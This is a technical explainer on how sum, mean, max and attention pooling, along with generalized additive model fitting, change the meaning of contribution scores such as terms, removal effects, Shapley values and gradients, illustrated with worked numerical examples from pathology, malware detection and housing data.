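# How Sum, Mean, Max and Attention Pooling Change the Meaning of Contribution Scores

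## What a contribution score is and where pooling enters

A contribution score is a number that an explanation assigns to one part of a model's input to represent that part's share in the model's decision. Such scores are common for models that take a large input and return a small output, such as a diagnosis from a microscope image or a label for a recording. Many of these models score the parts of the input separately and then combine the scores, a step known as pooling. Since the model has already computed the scores, displaying them over the input as a heat map to explain the decision takes almost no extra work, but what they mean depends on the pooling rule.

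### From tissue slide to diagnosis

In pathology, for example, a whole-slide image is a digital scan of a piece of tissue. It can be up to 100,000 times larger than the 256 × 256 pixel photographs that researchers usually train image models on (Song, Jaume and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence for Digital and Computational Pathology*). No network can comfortably process an image that large at once, so software removes the background and cuts the tissue into small patches. Each patch is an item, a part of the input that receives its own score. In other models, the items are tokens, audio frames or the columns of a table. All the items behind one decision form a bag. In the three slide collections used in *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022), the average number of patches per slide ranged from 795 to 1,462.

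An encoder, usually a network already trained on other images, turns each patch into a vector of perhaps 1,024 numbers. In the simplest design, a small scoring layer then reduces each vector to a single number, the item score. A pooling function combines the item scores of the whole bag into one value. The head, the last part of the model, turns that value into a decision, and may only need to convert it into a probability or compare it with a threshold. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) describes the output of such a classifier as an amount of evidence for or against a class.

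The logit is the model's output before it is converted into a probability. An explanation can measure contributions on either scale, and the choice matters because equal changes in the logit can produce very different changes in probability. A drop in the logit from 1 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50, while a drop from 6 to 5 lowers it by less than half a percentage point. Neither drop changes the decision unless it crosses the decision threshold.

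The pathologist's diagnosis covers the slide, and as a rule nobody has labelled the patches. Multiple instance learning is the training of an item-based model when only whole bags carry labels. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, set it out as follows. A bag $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$ has a known label $Y$, either 0 or 1. Each item has a label $y_i$ of its own, but these labels stay hidden during training. The link between the two levels is

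$$Y = \max_i \, y_i ,$$

so a bag is positive if at least one of its items is. The order of the items carries no information, and bags may differ in size. For cancer the assumption is natural: a malignant slide, if one takes enough patches from it, contains a malignant patch somewhere, and a benign slide contains none. It fits other diagnoses less well. In the brain scans that Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification*, studied, a haemorrhage fills about 12 neighbouring slices on average, while the signs of Alzheimer's disease probably spread thinly over many. The maximum in the formula is also a statement about labels only. It does not oblige anyone to build a model that pools by taking a maximum.

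A cruder alternative is to copy the slide's label onto every patch and train on the patches directly. Song and colleagues note that this works when the diseased region fills most of the slide. When the region fills a small part, as with metastases in a lymph node, most of the copied labels are wrong.

### Pooling scores or pooling vectors

Pooling can happen at two points in the pipeline. Write $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the classifier and $\sigma$ for the pooling function. Harvey and colleagues distinguish

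$$\hat{y} = \sigma(g(f(x))) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y} = g(\sigma(f(x))).$$

In the left-hand design, the classifier scores each item separately, and the model pools those scores to produce the output. In the right-hand design, the model pools the item vectors into one vector for the bag, and the classifier, called the head, scores only that vector.

Only the left-hand design computes a number for each item before producing the output. *SEA-Net* (2026), a method for classifying time series, relies on this ordering to show which time points contained the evidence. *No negatives needed* (2025), on detecting tumours, uses it because the patch predictions can be displayed directly. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that averaging the vectors first "does not produce instance-level predictions" ("instance" is the usual word in this literature for an item).

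A model's calculation does not always divide a bag's score among its patches. Suppose two patches have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pooling function adds them, and the head multiplies the two coordinates of the result. The bag then scores 1 × 1 = 1, while each patch alone scores 0. The score of 1 comes from the two patches together, so any division of it between them has to come from outside the model.

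Linear heads are an exception. If the head computes $w \cdot z + b$ from the pooled vector $z$, then applying $w$ before or after a sum, a mean or a weighted average gives the same result, and $w \cdot h_i$ can serve as the score of the item with vector $h_i$. The constant $b$ belongs to no item. This does not hold in general for max pooling, because the largest value in each coordinate may come from a different item.

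When the head is non-linear, one workaround is to pass a single item's vector through the trained head as though it were a bag of one, as Liu and Ji (2024) do in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*. This yields a score on the same scale as the bag's, but the head was trained on pooled vectors, and a single item's vector may be unlike any of them. Javed and colleagues instead change the model by moving the head inside the sum, so that it scores each patch separately and the model adds up the results. Accuracy on their three datasets was comparable to or better than that of the standard attention model. However, the head can no longer combine evidence across patches. If it scores each of the two patches above at 0, the model must also score the pair at 0, whereas the multiplying head scored the pair at 1.

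Vectors are pooled instead of item scores mainly to improve accuracy on bags. A classifier trained without item labels may score items badly, and Ilse and colleagues point out that its errors directly affect the bag's result.

### Sum, mean, max and attention

Let a bag of $n$ items have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The table gives the four pooling functions and their outputs for a bag of four items that score 6, 3, 2 and 1.

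| Pooling function | Formula | Output for 6, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i s_i$ | 12 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | 3 |
| Max | $\max_i s_i$ | 6 |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i s_i$, with $a_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i a_i = 1$ | between 1 and 6, depending on the weights |

The same formulas apply to vectors, with $h_i$ in place of $s_i$ and the maximum taken coordinate by coordinate.

The attention weights $a_i$ come from a small network that learns along with the rest of the model. In the version that Ilse and colleagues introduced,

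$$a_i = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_i)\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)} ,$$

where training sets the matrix $V$ and the vector $w$ (which has nothing to do with the $w$ of the linear head). The network gives each item a raw number, the exponential makes it positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one. Because of that division an item's weight depends on everything else in the bag. Practitioners often display these weights as contributions, a habit that Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, criticise.

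Mean and max pooling are extreme cases of attention pooling. The mean gives every item a weight of $1/n$, and the max gives the highest-scoring item a weight of one. The sum differs because it gives every item a weight of one, so its weights add up to $n$ rather than one. The plain functions remain useful even when learned attention is available. Harvey and colleagues found that mean pooling matched or beat recent multiple instance learning methods and 3D networks on four of six moderate-sized brain-scan tasks.

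A heat map of item scores shows the same 1 for the item scored 1 whether the model outputs 12, 3 or 6. To say how much that item contributed, we need to define "contributed" as well as know the pooling function. The word is used in at least four senses, which agree only in a special case.

### Four meanings of a contribution

A reader may take the score to be a term, that is, the item's summand when one writes the output as a sum over items. This reading comes from statistics. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, defined a class of models in which each feature passes through its own curve and the model adds up the results:

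$$E(Y \mid X_1, \dots, X_p) = t_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} t_j(X_j).$$

The $t_j$ are smooth functions estimated from data. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum gives the logit instead of the expected value of $Y$. Feature $j$ adds $t_j(X_j)$ regardless of the other features' values, so a reader can plot $t_j$ and read its contribution off the curve. The slide model of Javed and colleagues is inspired by generalized additive models, but it uses the same scoring function for every patch instead of a separate function for each feature.

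Even a term involves an implicit comparison. Hastie and Tibshirani standardise each function to average zero over the data, so a term of zero means "typical for this feature", not "absent". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a plain linear model, the term $\beta_j x_j$ compares the feature's actual value with zero. Zero may or may not be a sensible alternative.

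Someone less interested in how the model does its arithmetic may want to know what would happen without the item. The removal effect is the output on the full bag $B$ minus the output without item $i$:

$$R_i = F(B) - F(B \setminus \{i\}).$$

A positive value means that the item supports the decision in question, and a negative value means that it counts against it. Unlike a term, the removal effect is defined for any model that can run on altered inputs. This includes the multiplying head of the toy case, where the removal effect is 1 for each patch if an empty position counts as (0, 0). The two effects add up to 2, although the output was 1.

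"Without the item" can mean either dropping the item, which shrinks the bag, or replacing it with a neutral value, which keeps the bag the same size. Dropping the item scored 1 leaves the scores 6, 3 and 2, while replacing its score with zero leaves 6, 3, 2 and 0. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) recommends dropping, because multiple instance learning models accept bags of any size and so need no artificial substitute. Most other models expect a fixed number of inputs, so the only options are some form of replacing or retraining without the feature.

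The difficulty with replacement is choosing a neutral value. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) surveyed 26 removal-based explanation methods, which set features to zero, turn pixels grey, blur image regions or draw values at random from the data, among other techniques. They argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because a large object such as a mountain remains visible. Chen and colleagues add that the choice of substitute heavily influences the resulting scores and that a truly neutral one may not exist. The stage of the pipeline at which the replacement happens also matters. An item score set to zero stays zero, but a grey patch still goes through the encoder and the scoring layer, which may give it a nonzero score.

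Removal effects have a known blind spot. If several items support the same decision, taking out any one of them may change nothing, and Early and colleagues note that even a key item can then look irrelevant. The Shapley value answers this by testing the item in every possible company. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 in "A value for n-person games", the paper that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley vector* cites as its origin. Chen and colleagues explain it with a firm whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find one employee's fair share, compute how much profit rises when she joins a given group of colleagues, and average that over all groups with suitable weights. For items in a bag,

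$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq B \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\bigr].$$

If the items are added one at a time in random order, the fraction in the formula is the probability that exactly the items in $S$ arrive before item $i$. With four items, there are 24 orders and eight possible sets $S$. The empty set and the set of all three other items each have weight 1/4, and the six sets of one or two items each have weight 1/12. The ordinary removal effect uses only one of these eight comparisons, where all three other items are already present.

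The formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values of all items add up to $F(B) - F(\emptyset)$, the output on the full bag minus the output on the empty one.
- Symmetry: two items that make the same difference to every set receive the same value.
- Dummy: an item that makes no difference to any set receives zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two functions, an item's value is the sum of its values for each.

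The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three axioms, because Shapley's wording of efficiency already covers the dummy case. Unlike the Shapley value, the removal effect does not satisfy efficiency, though it does satisfy symmetry, additivity and the dummy condition. In the toy case, with the same convention for empty positions, each patch has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the two values add up to the output.

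The Shapley formula requires the model's output on the empty bag. When items are removed by dropping them, the mean and maximum of an empty bag are undefined, so someone has to choose a value. The number of sets also doubles with every item. A slide of 795 patches has more than $10^{239}$ sets, while computing all the removal effects takes 796 runs of the model. Software for general models therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of sets.

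The last of the four meanings is sensitivity. The gradient $\partial F / \partial s_i$ tells how fast the output changes as the item's score changes slightly. It is a rate, and for that reason alone an odd thing to call a share. Samek and colleagues show how to get from one to the other. Near a reference input $\tilde{x}$ the output is roughly

$$F(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x}) \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

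provided that the output at the reference input is zero, and each summand can count as a contribution. It is large only if the model is sensitive to the feature and the feature also differs from its reference value. The approximation holds for mild curvature. In deep networks the gradient with respect to pixels can be erratic: on successive video frames of a weightlifter, Samek and colleagues observed it changing much faster than the network's prediction of "barbell". The gradient with respect to an item score is better behaved, since only the pooling function and the head lie between that score and the output. For the item scored 1 it describes what a rise to 1.01 would do, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the item were gone.

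## Sum pooling: when a score is an exact term

An item score is easiest to interpret when the model simply adds the scores up. Suppose that the output for a bag $B$ is

$$F(B) = c + \sum_{i \in B} s_i ,$$

where $c$ is a constant and each score $s_i$ depends on item $i$ alone. The term, the removal effect and the Shapley value of an item are then the same number, namely its score, provided that an absent item counts as zero.

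### Why the three measures agree

Take any set $S$ of items that does not contain item $i$. Adding the item changes the output by

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) = s_i ,$$

because the constant and the other scores appear in both outputs and drop out of the difference. The result is the same for every $S$. The removal effect is one of these differences and the Shapley value is an average of them, so both equal $s_i$. Covert and colleagues show that several other attribution methods are also weighted averages of such differences. One is the Banzhaf value, which gives every set equal weight. For a plain sum it returns $s_i$ as well.

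With the scores 6, 3, 2 and 1 and a constant of zero, the output is 12. Dropping the item scored 3 leaves 9, so its removal effect is 3. The item also adds 3 in each of the 24 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 3. Replacing an item's score with zero has the same effect as dropping the item, since zeros do not change a sum. Scores also add across groups, so if the decision threshold is 5, a reader can tell from the scores alone that the decision would survive losing the item scored 6, but not losing the items scored 6 and 3 together. Only the gradient is uninformative here, because it equals 1 for every item.

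Counting absent items as zero is the kind of choice that Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask studies to report, using the ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. If "absent" instead means "replaced by an ordinary item", and an ordinary item scores 2, the four contributions become 4, 1, 0 and −1. They add up to 4, which is the output of 12 minus the 8 that four ordinary items would produce. The differences between items stay the same, but the ratios change, so the first item now counts for four times as much as the second instead of twice as much.

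*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a related result for the weighted naive Bayes classifier, which adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. With two classes and a suitable reference distribution, each feature's contribution differs from its Shapley value only by a shift that is the same for every individual. The difference between two people on one feature is therefore the same under either score, but the difference between two features within one person may not be, because each feature can have its own shift.

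An item's term also differs from its removal effect if items influence one another's scores, as in encoders that pass information between patches or tokens. If deleting the item scored 1 also lowers the first item's score from 6 to 4, the output falls from 12 to 9, so the deleted item has a removal effect of 3 even though its term is 1.

### Constants inside the item scorer

A linear scoring layer usually has a constant of its own, so that $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ for an item with vector $h_i$. For a bag of $n$ items the output is then

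$$F(B) = c + w \cdot \sum_{i} h_i + nb .$$

The model adds $c$ once and $b$ once per item. If $b$ were 0.01, this constant would add 7.95 to the score of a slide with 795 patches and 14.62 to that of a slide with 1,462. The difference of 6.67 has nothing to do with the tissue, but on the logit scale it is enough to raise a probability from 0.04 to 0.97.

The inner constant also means that dropping an item has a different effect from replacing its vector with zeros. Dropping the item removes its $b$ too, so the effect is $w \cdot h_i + b$. Replacing its vector with zeros leaves $b$ in the sum, so the effect is only $w \cdot h_i$.

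If all training bags have the same size, the data don't determine the zero point of the item scores. For a bag of four, the scores 6, 3, 2 and 1 with $c = 0$ give 12, as do the scores 5, 2, 1 and 0 with $c = 4$. Two models that differ in this way give the same output for every bag of four, but the last item contributes 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, so dropping it gives 11 in the first and 12 in the second. Training on bags of different sizes can resolve the ambiguity, because the two models then make different predictions.

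### Dependence on bag size

Even without an inner constant, a sum can grow as items are added. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to treat a small input as equivalent to a larger one in models that accept inputs of any size. One pads it with zeros and the other duplicates every element. The table applies both to the example bag and adds a case where the new items have small positive scores.

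| Bag | Sum | Mean | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| The same with four zeros added | 12 | 1.5 | 6 |
| The same with every item duplicated | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| The same with four items scored 1 added | 16 | 2 | 6 |

Duplication changes a sum but padding does not, and the reverse is true of a mean. A sum therefore suits questions about an amount, such as how much tumour a slide contains, where blank tissue should not matter and twice the tumour should count double. It works poorly if a laboratory changes the patch size. Halving the side length of the patches produces four times as many from the same tissue, so the output roughly quadruples if the scores stay similar.

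An item's term stays the same in all four rows, so terms are comparable between bags. Shares of the output are not comparable, since the item scored 6 accounts for half of the original output but a quarter of the output after duplication.

*Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) compares sum, mean and max pooling for finding the component that caused a software failure. The method measures how far each of a component's metrics, such as processor use or response time, departs from its normal level, then pools these anomaly scores to rank the components. Some components report more metrics than others, and Pham notes that this alone should not move them up the ranking. Adding unremarkable metrics leaves the maximum unchanged, dilutes the mean, and can only increase the sum, because anomaly scores are never negative.

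In practice, the choice of pooling hardly mattered. On 735 deliberately caused failures, the method ranked the right component first in 69% of cases with the sum and in 68% with either the mean or the max, averaged over fault types. But this was a weak test of bag size, because most bags held only a few items. The systems averaged roughly three to six metrics per component, and the method pooled internal and external metrics separately. The comparison also covered only the ranking of components, which can stay the same even when the pooled values change a lot.

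### Terms that cancel

Adding a fifth item with a score of −12 to the example bag makes the output 0. The terms are still exact, and removing the first item would still lower the output by 6. But the terms no longer work as shares of the output, because 6 divided by 0 is undefined. If the fifth score were −11 instead, the output would be 1 and the first item's share would be 600%.

A bag of five zeros also gives 0, so an output of 0 can mean either no evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Showing the positive and negative totals separately, here 12 and −12, preserves this distinction, but a heat map of only the positive scores does not.

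Many malware detectors reduce an app to a checklist of features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear models and standard neural networks on such checklists are sum-pooled models "in disguise", because the first layer in effect looks up a learned vector for each feature present and adds the vectors. Adding benign features to a malicious app can therefore offset the evidence against it without removing any of that evidence.

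This can happen because negative values from the added features cancel positive ones, or because many small benign contributions together outweigh a few large malicious ones. The second is plausible because apps can have many features, with a median of 199 and a maximum of 36,265 in the dataset. In a linear detector the malicious features keep their original terms, so a display of the largest positive terms would look just as alarming after the verdict had changed to benign.

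One defence is to build the model so that adding a feature can never lower the malware score. For sum pooling, this requires non-negative item values and a head whose output never falls when its inputs rise. None of the attacks that added features succeeded against models with this property. The drawback is that benign features can no longer count as evidence that an app is safe. In the sum-pooled version, the constraint on the head reduced the F1 score, which penalises both missed malware and false alarms, from 37.8 to 36.3. Herzog and colleagues preferred a max-pooled version, whose F1 score fell further, from 48.1 to 38.4, but remained higher.

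### A head after the sum

Most classifiers convert the sum into a probability, and this step alone is enough to make the three measures differ. Suppose the constant is −2 and each of two items adds 3 to the logit.

| Items present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | 0.119 |
| One | 1 | 0.731 |
| Both | 4 | 0.982 |

On the logit scale, each item contributes 3 by all three measures, and together they account for the whole rise of 6. On the probability scale, removing either item lowers the output by 0.251, so the two removal effects add up to 0.502, while the total change is 0.863. They fall short because the first item added raises the probability by 0.612 and the second by only 0.251. The Shapley value averages these two increases and gives each item 0.431, so the items' values add up to the total change.

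Removal effects can also add up to more than the total change. With a constant of −6, the probability is 0.002 with neither item, 0.047 with one and 0.5 with both. Each removal effect is then 0.453, so the two sum to 0.905, while the total change is 0.498. Although each item adds 3 to the logit in both cases, either one appears nearly sufficient without the other near the top of the probability curve, and both appear necessary near the bottom.

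Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested whether explanations improve when they use log-odds (the logit, for a yes-or-no question) instead of probabilities. The audit covered seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. These models are often very confident, which hides the effect of removing a word.

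The experiments used KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting an additive model to the outputs for many subsets of the words. On ordinary text, switching to log-odds did not consistently help. Delaunay also added rules to the inputs that told the models to change their answer when certain code words appeared. When any one of several words was enough to change the answer and the probabilities were close to 1, log-odds recovered the rule more reliably. When two words had to appear together, log-odds did worse. Probabilities close to zero have extreme log-odds, which can dominate the fit.

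The mixed result doesn't count against using logit terms in a model that adds item scores, because these language models don't add them. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the additive fit accounted for a median of only a third of the weighted variation in log-odds, and for about 3% of the variation in probability. Taking logarithms undoes the last step of the calculation, but not any earlier mixing of words.

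The scale also matters when "absent" means averaging over plausible replacements. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the log-odds of an average probability can differ from the average log-odds. In one of its examples, the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance. Their average is 2, or a probability of 0.88. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.74, or log-odds of about 1.05. Two explanations of the same credit decision could therefore differ by almost a full logit because one averages log-odds and the other averages probabilities.

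Attributions are also easier to compute for the logit than for the probability. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that in logistic regression and naive Bayes, attribution is immediate on the log-odds scale because the model is additive there. Computing exact Shapley values for the probability is #P-hard in general, even when the features are statistically independent, so no efficient algorithm is known. For an additive model with a probability output, the simplest faithful display is therefore the list of logit terms with the constant, followed by the final probability. Converting each term into percentage points would bring back the discrepancy in the table.

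### The price of the additive form

An additive model cannot reproduce the multiplying head of the earlier toy case, which gave 1 for two items together and 0 for either alone. If the model gives the items contributions $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, its errors over the four possible subsets add up to

$$0 + |\alpha_1| + |\alpha_2| + |1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2| \ge 1 .$$

No choice of contributions brings the total below 1. Assigning 0 to both items reaches this minimum and is wrong only when both are present. Assigning 1/2 to each also reaches it, and is right when both are present and wrong whenever only one is.

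You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, proved a general bound of this type. They define the insertion error of a subset $S$ as

$$\left| f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \right| ,$$

where $f^*$ is the function to be learned and $x_S$ is the input with every feature outside $S$ set to zero. The total insertion error adds this up over all subsets. For their theorem, they divide the features into three equal groups. The target is the product of all features in the first two groups plus the product of all features in the last two. They derived a lower bound on the total error of any model that gives each feature its own contribution, and their calculations show the bound growing exponentially with the number of features. You and colleagues describe such features as correlated, although the difficulty comes from the target multiplying them.

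The exponential growth in total error is less serious than it sounds, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. With 30 features, all equal to 1, a model that assigns zero to every feature has a total error of 2,048, spread over more than a billion subsets. The average error per subset is tiny and shrinks further as features are added. The theorem does establish that no set of per-feature contributions can match this target on every subset.

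They address the problem by scoring groups of features. In the two-item case, one group containing both items, with a contribution of 1 that counts only when both are present, gives the right answer for all four subsets. More generally, they prove that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups to achieve zero insertion and deletion error.

The method built on this result, also called Sum-of-Parts, learns the groups from data. An attention module selects up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of an image's patches. A pretrained network then classifies each group with the rest of the image masked out, and a second attention module weights and adds the results. On the image benchmark ImageNet-S, the method's error rate was 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the unrestricted network and 50.1% for BagNet, an earlier model that adds up evidence from fixed image patches. The gap to the unrestricted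 network was smaller on a reading-comprehension task, where the error rates were 36.6% for Sum-of-Parts and 31.8% for the unrestricted network. The loss of accuracy from additivity thus depends on the task, and Javed and colleagues found none on their pathology slides.

Scoring groups also means that each score describes a fifth of the image, and the sum doesn't divide that score among the patches in the group. The score isn't the effect of removing the group either, because the final attention weights add up to one, so dropping a group can change the weights of the others.

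## Generalized additive models and Shapley values: several ways to split one sum

Once a model is fixed, its terms are exact, but training does not always determine them uniquely. Training fits only the sum of the terms to the data, and many sets of terms can fit equally well. This is easiest to see in generalized additive models, where the items are the columns of a table and each column has its own curve.

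### Constants can move between terms

Adding 1 to every value of one curve and subtracting 1 from every value of another changes two contributions but no prediction. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024), which models patients' survival times, gives this example. Every row of a table has the same columns, so the data cannot determine the zero point of a curve, just as they cannot determine the zero point of item scores when all bags have the same size.

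Centring repairs this. It subtracts from each curve its average over the $n$ rows of training data and adds that average to the model's constant. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) gives the step as

$$f_j(x_j) \leftarrow f_j(x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f_j\bigl(x_j^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Suppose two curves give a loan applicant 4 and 1, and average 3 and −1 over the training data. Subtracting the averages gives centred contributions of 1 and 2, and the constant rises by 2. If training had shifted the first curve up by 1 and the second down by 1, the raw contributions would have been 5 and 0, but the centred ones would still be 1 and 2. Centring also reverses the ranking of the two features, because most of the first feature's 4 also goes to the average applicant.

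A centred term compares the applicant with the average of a particular dataset, so centring on approved applicants instead of all applicants would shift the term.

### Under concurvity, whole functions can move

Centring does not help if a table contains the same column twice, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row. The models $3x_1$ and $5x_1 - 2x_2$ then make the same prediction for every row, and if the columns average zero, both models are already centred. Yet in a row where both columns equal 1, the first model gives contributions of 3 and 0, and the second gives 5 and −2.

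This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which functions of some features can approximate a function of another. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, a review, define it as the existence of functions $h_1, \dots, h_D$ such that

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

We can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to feature $i$'s curve and subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from feature $j$'s curve, and the predictions stay almost the same. In the example, the functions are $x_1$ and $x_2$ themselves, and the multiple is 2.

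Concurvity can occur even when features are uncorrelated. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution and set $x_2 = |x_1|$. Their correlation is zero, but a flexible curve can turn $x_1$ into an exact copy of $x_2$. Zhang, Martinelli and John warn that flexible curves make concurvity worse. This matters for neural additive models, which use a small neural network for each curve.

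*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes population concurvity, where the overlap exists in the whole population, from empirical concurvity, where flexible functions happen to match on the training points. More data may remove empirical concurvity, but cannot separate two columns that are always identical.

The models that agree on the data are still different functions. The table compares four of them.

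| Fitted model | Contributions at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ | Output at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| $3x_2$ | 0 and 3 | 0 |
| $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $5x_1 - 2x_2$ | 5 and −2 | 5 |

An auditor who can run the trained model on any input can therefore recover its terms, up to constants. The data do not determine which of these models training will produce. The contributions 5 and −2 correctly describe the fourth model, but they are not evidence that the second feature lowers the real outcome.

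Some training methods tend toward a particular split. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (Bosschieter, França and colleagues, 2025) studies explainable boosting machines, which build each curve from many small decision trees. On a million synthetic rows with a duplicated feature, each copy's curve learned half of the signal, as in the third row of the table. Other methods are designed to assign the whole signal to one copy.

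Their remedy is to score groups of features. A feature's usual importance is the average absolute size of its term. For a group, they first add the terms within each row and then average the absolute values of the sums. The duplicated pair got twice the importance of either copy. In all four models in the table, the pair contributes 3, so the group score stays the same even though the individual scores change with how the model splits that 3. Computing the group score requires no retraining, because it only adds terms the model already has.

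Large terms that cancel are not always a symptom of concurvity. In another of their experiments, the second feature was the first plus a small random amount, and the outcome depended on which was larger. Both curves were needed and had opposite slopes, so the pair had lower importance than either feature alone.

### Penalties and repeated fits

Models with nearly equal accuracy can also use different features. Zhang, Martinelli and John fitted neural additive models to synthetic data with seven features, in which the outcome depended directly on the first, fifth and sixth. The fifth was the square of the third plus a little noise, so the third could replace it. The root-mean-square error on test data, averaged over five random seeds, was 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with the third in place of the fifth. The standard deviations were about 0.01, and a model with all seven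 features had an error of 0.521. An analyst who didn't know the formula would have little reason to prefer one set of three features over the other.

Siems and colleagues tried to reduce the ambiguity during training. Their penalty is the average absolute correlation between the terms of different features:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\bigr)\bigr| ,$$

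where $p$ is the number of features. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda R_\perp$, with $\lambda$ setting the strength. For the duplicated column, the terms $ax_1$ and $bx_2$ have a correlation of 1 or −1 unless $a$ or $b$ is zero. The penalty therefore rules out 5 and −2, as well as the even split, but it is indifferent between $3x_1$ and $3x_2$.

Siems and colleagues observed the same thing in a test where the outcome equaled the first feature. When the second feature was an exact copy of the first, the penalised model relied on one or the other depending on its random starting point. It used the correct feature more often when the two had a correlation of 0.9.

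They also trained neural additive models on California Housing, a standard dataset for predicting house values by district, from 60 random starting points with and without the penalty. Without it, the contributions of the number of households and the population largely cancelled. The penalty made both contributions small and reduced the variation in feature importances between runs, but it raised test error from about 0.58 to 0.64. For correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, however, the importances fell into two clusters, because the penalty favours using only one feature of the pair. Someone who trained the model only once would not see that another run might have favoured the other feature.

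Zhang and colleagues also object that terms can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. They used two features with a correlation of 0.9 and the target $\min(x_1, x_2) - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$. As the penalty grew, the fitted curves became less correlated but remained non-linearly related, so it was still hard to say what each feature contributed. They suggest penalising non-linear dependence as well. When concurvity is strong, they prefer showing experts several good models instead of one.

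If the terms are so loosely determined, unrelated training methods might be expected to produce different curves. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, tested this on California Housing with 20,433 districts and eight features. The four methods were:

- a neural additive model with all its networks trained together;
- backfitting, which refits one curve at a time to whatever the others leave unexplained;
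- a single shared network that produces every curve;
- an ensemble of decision trees with one split each.

After centring, the methods' curves for median income coincided over the full range, and those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided wherever data were plentiful. The curves diverged mainly at extreme values of features such as average occupancy, where there were few districts.

This agreement is good evidence that the main curves are not artifacts of one algorithm, especially since the trees produce steps while the networks produce smooth curves. It is weaker evidence for strongly correlated features. Average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, and Di Cecco notes that agreement on them may partly reflect a shared bias toward smooth curves. If all four methods resolve an ambiguity the same way, comparing them cannot reveal it. Under concurvity, two fully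 trained models can also end up with different splits, which contradicts Di Cecco's conclusion that when two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging.

Siems and colleagues saw greater variation on the same benchmark, possibly because their version had different columns. It included totals, such as the numbers of bedrooms and households, which rise and fall together, while Di Cecco's used averages, such as average rooms and occupancy.

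Agreement on the curves also does not mean that an additive model suits the data. The four methods had mean squared errors between 0.338 and 0.388, compared with 0.282 for an unrestricted network. Di Cecco attributes the gap mainly to the joint effect of latitude and longitude, which no sum of separate curves can capture.

### Splitting an interaction

Adding terms for pairs of features can close such a gap, but it creates another ambiguity. Take the model

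$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

at the input (2, 3), where the output is 2 + 3 + 6 = 11. The 6 belongs to both features. With zero standing for an absent feature, the outputs are 0 with neither feature, 2 with only the first and 3 with only the second.

The first feature adds 2 if it arrives first and 11 − 3 = 8 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The second feature adds 3 or 9, so its Shapley value is 6. Each feature's Shapley value is its own term plus half of the product.

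Other conventions treat the 6 differently. Removal effects give the full 6 to each feature, so the contributions are 8 and 9, which add up to 17. A fixed order gives the full 6 to the last feature, so the contributions are 2 and 9 or 8 and 3, depending on the order. An explanation can also leave the product undivided and report 2, 3 and a joint contribution of 6.

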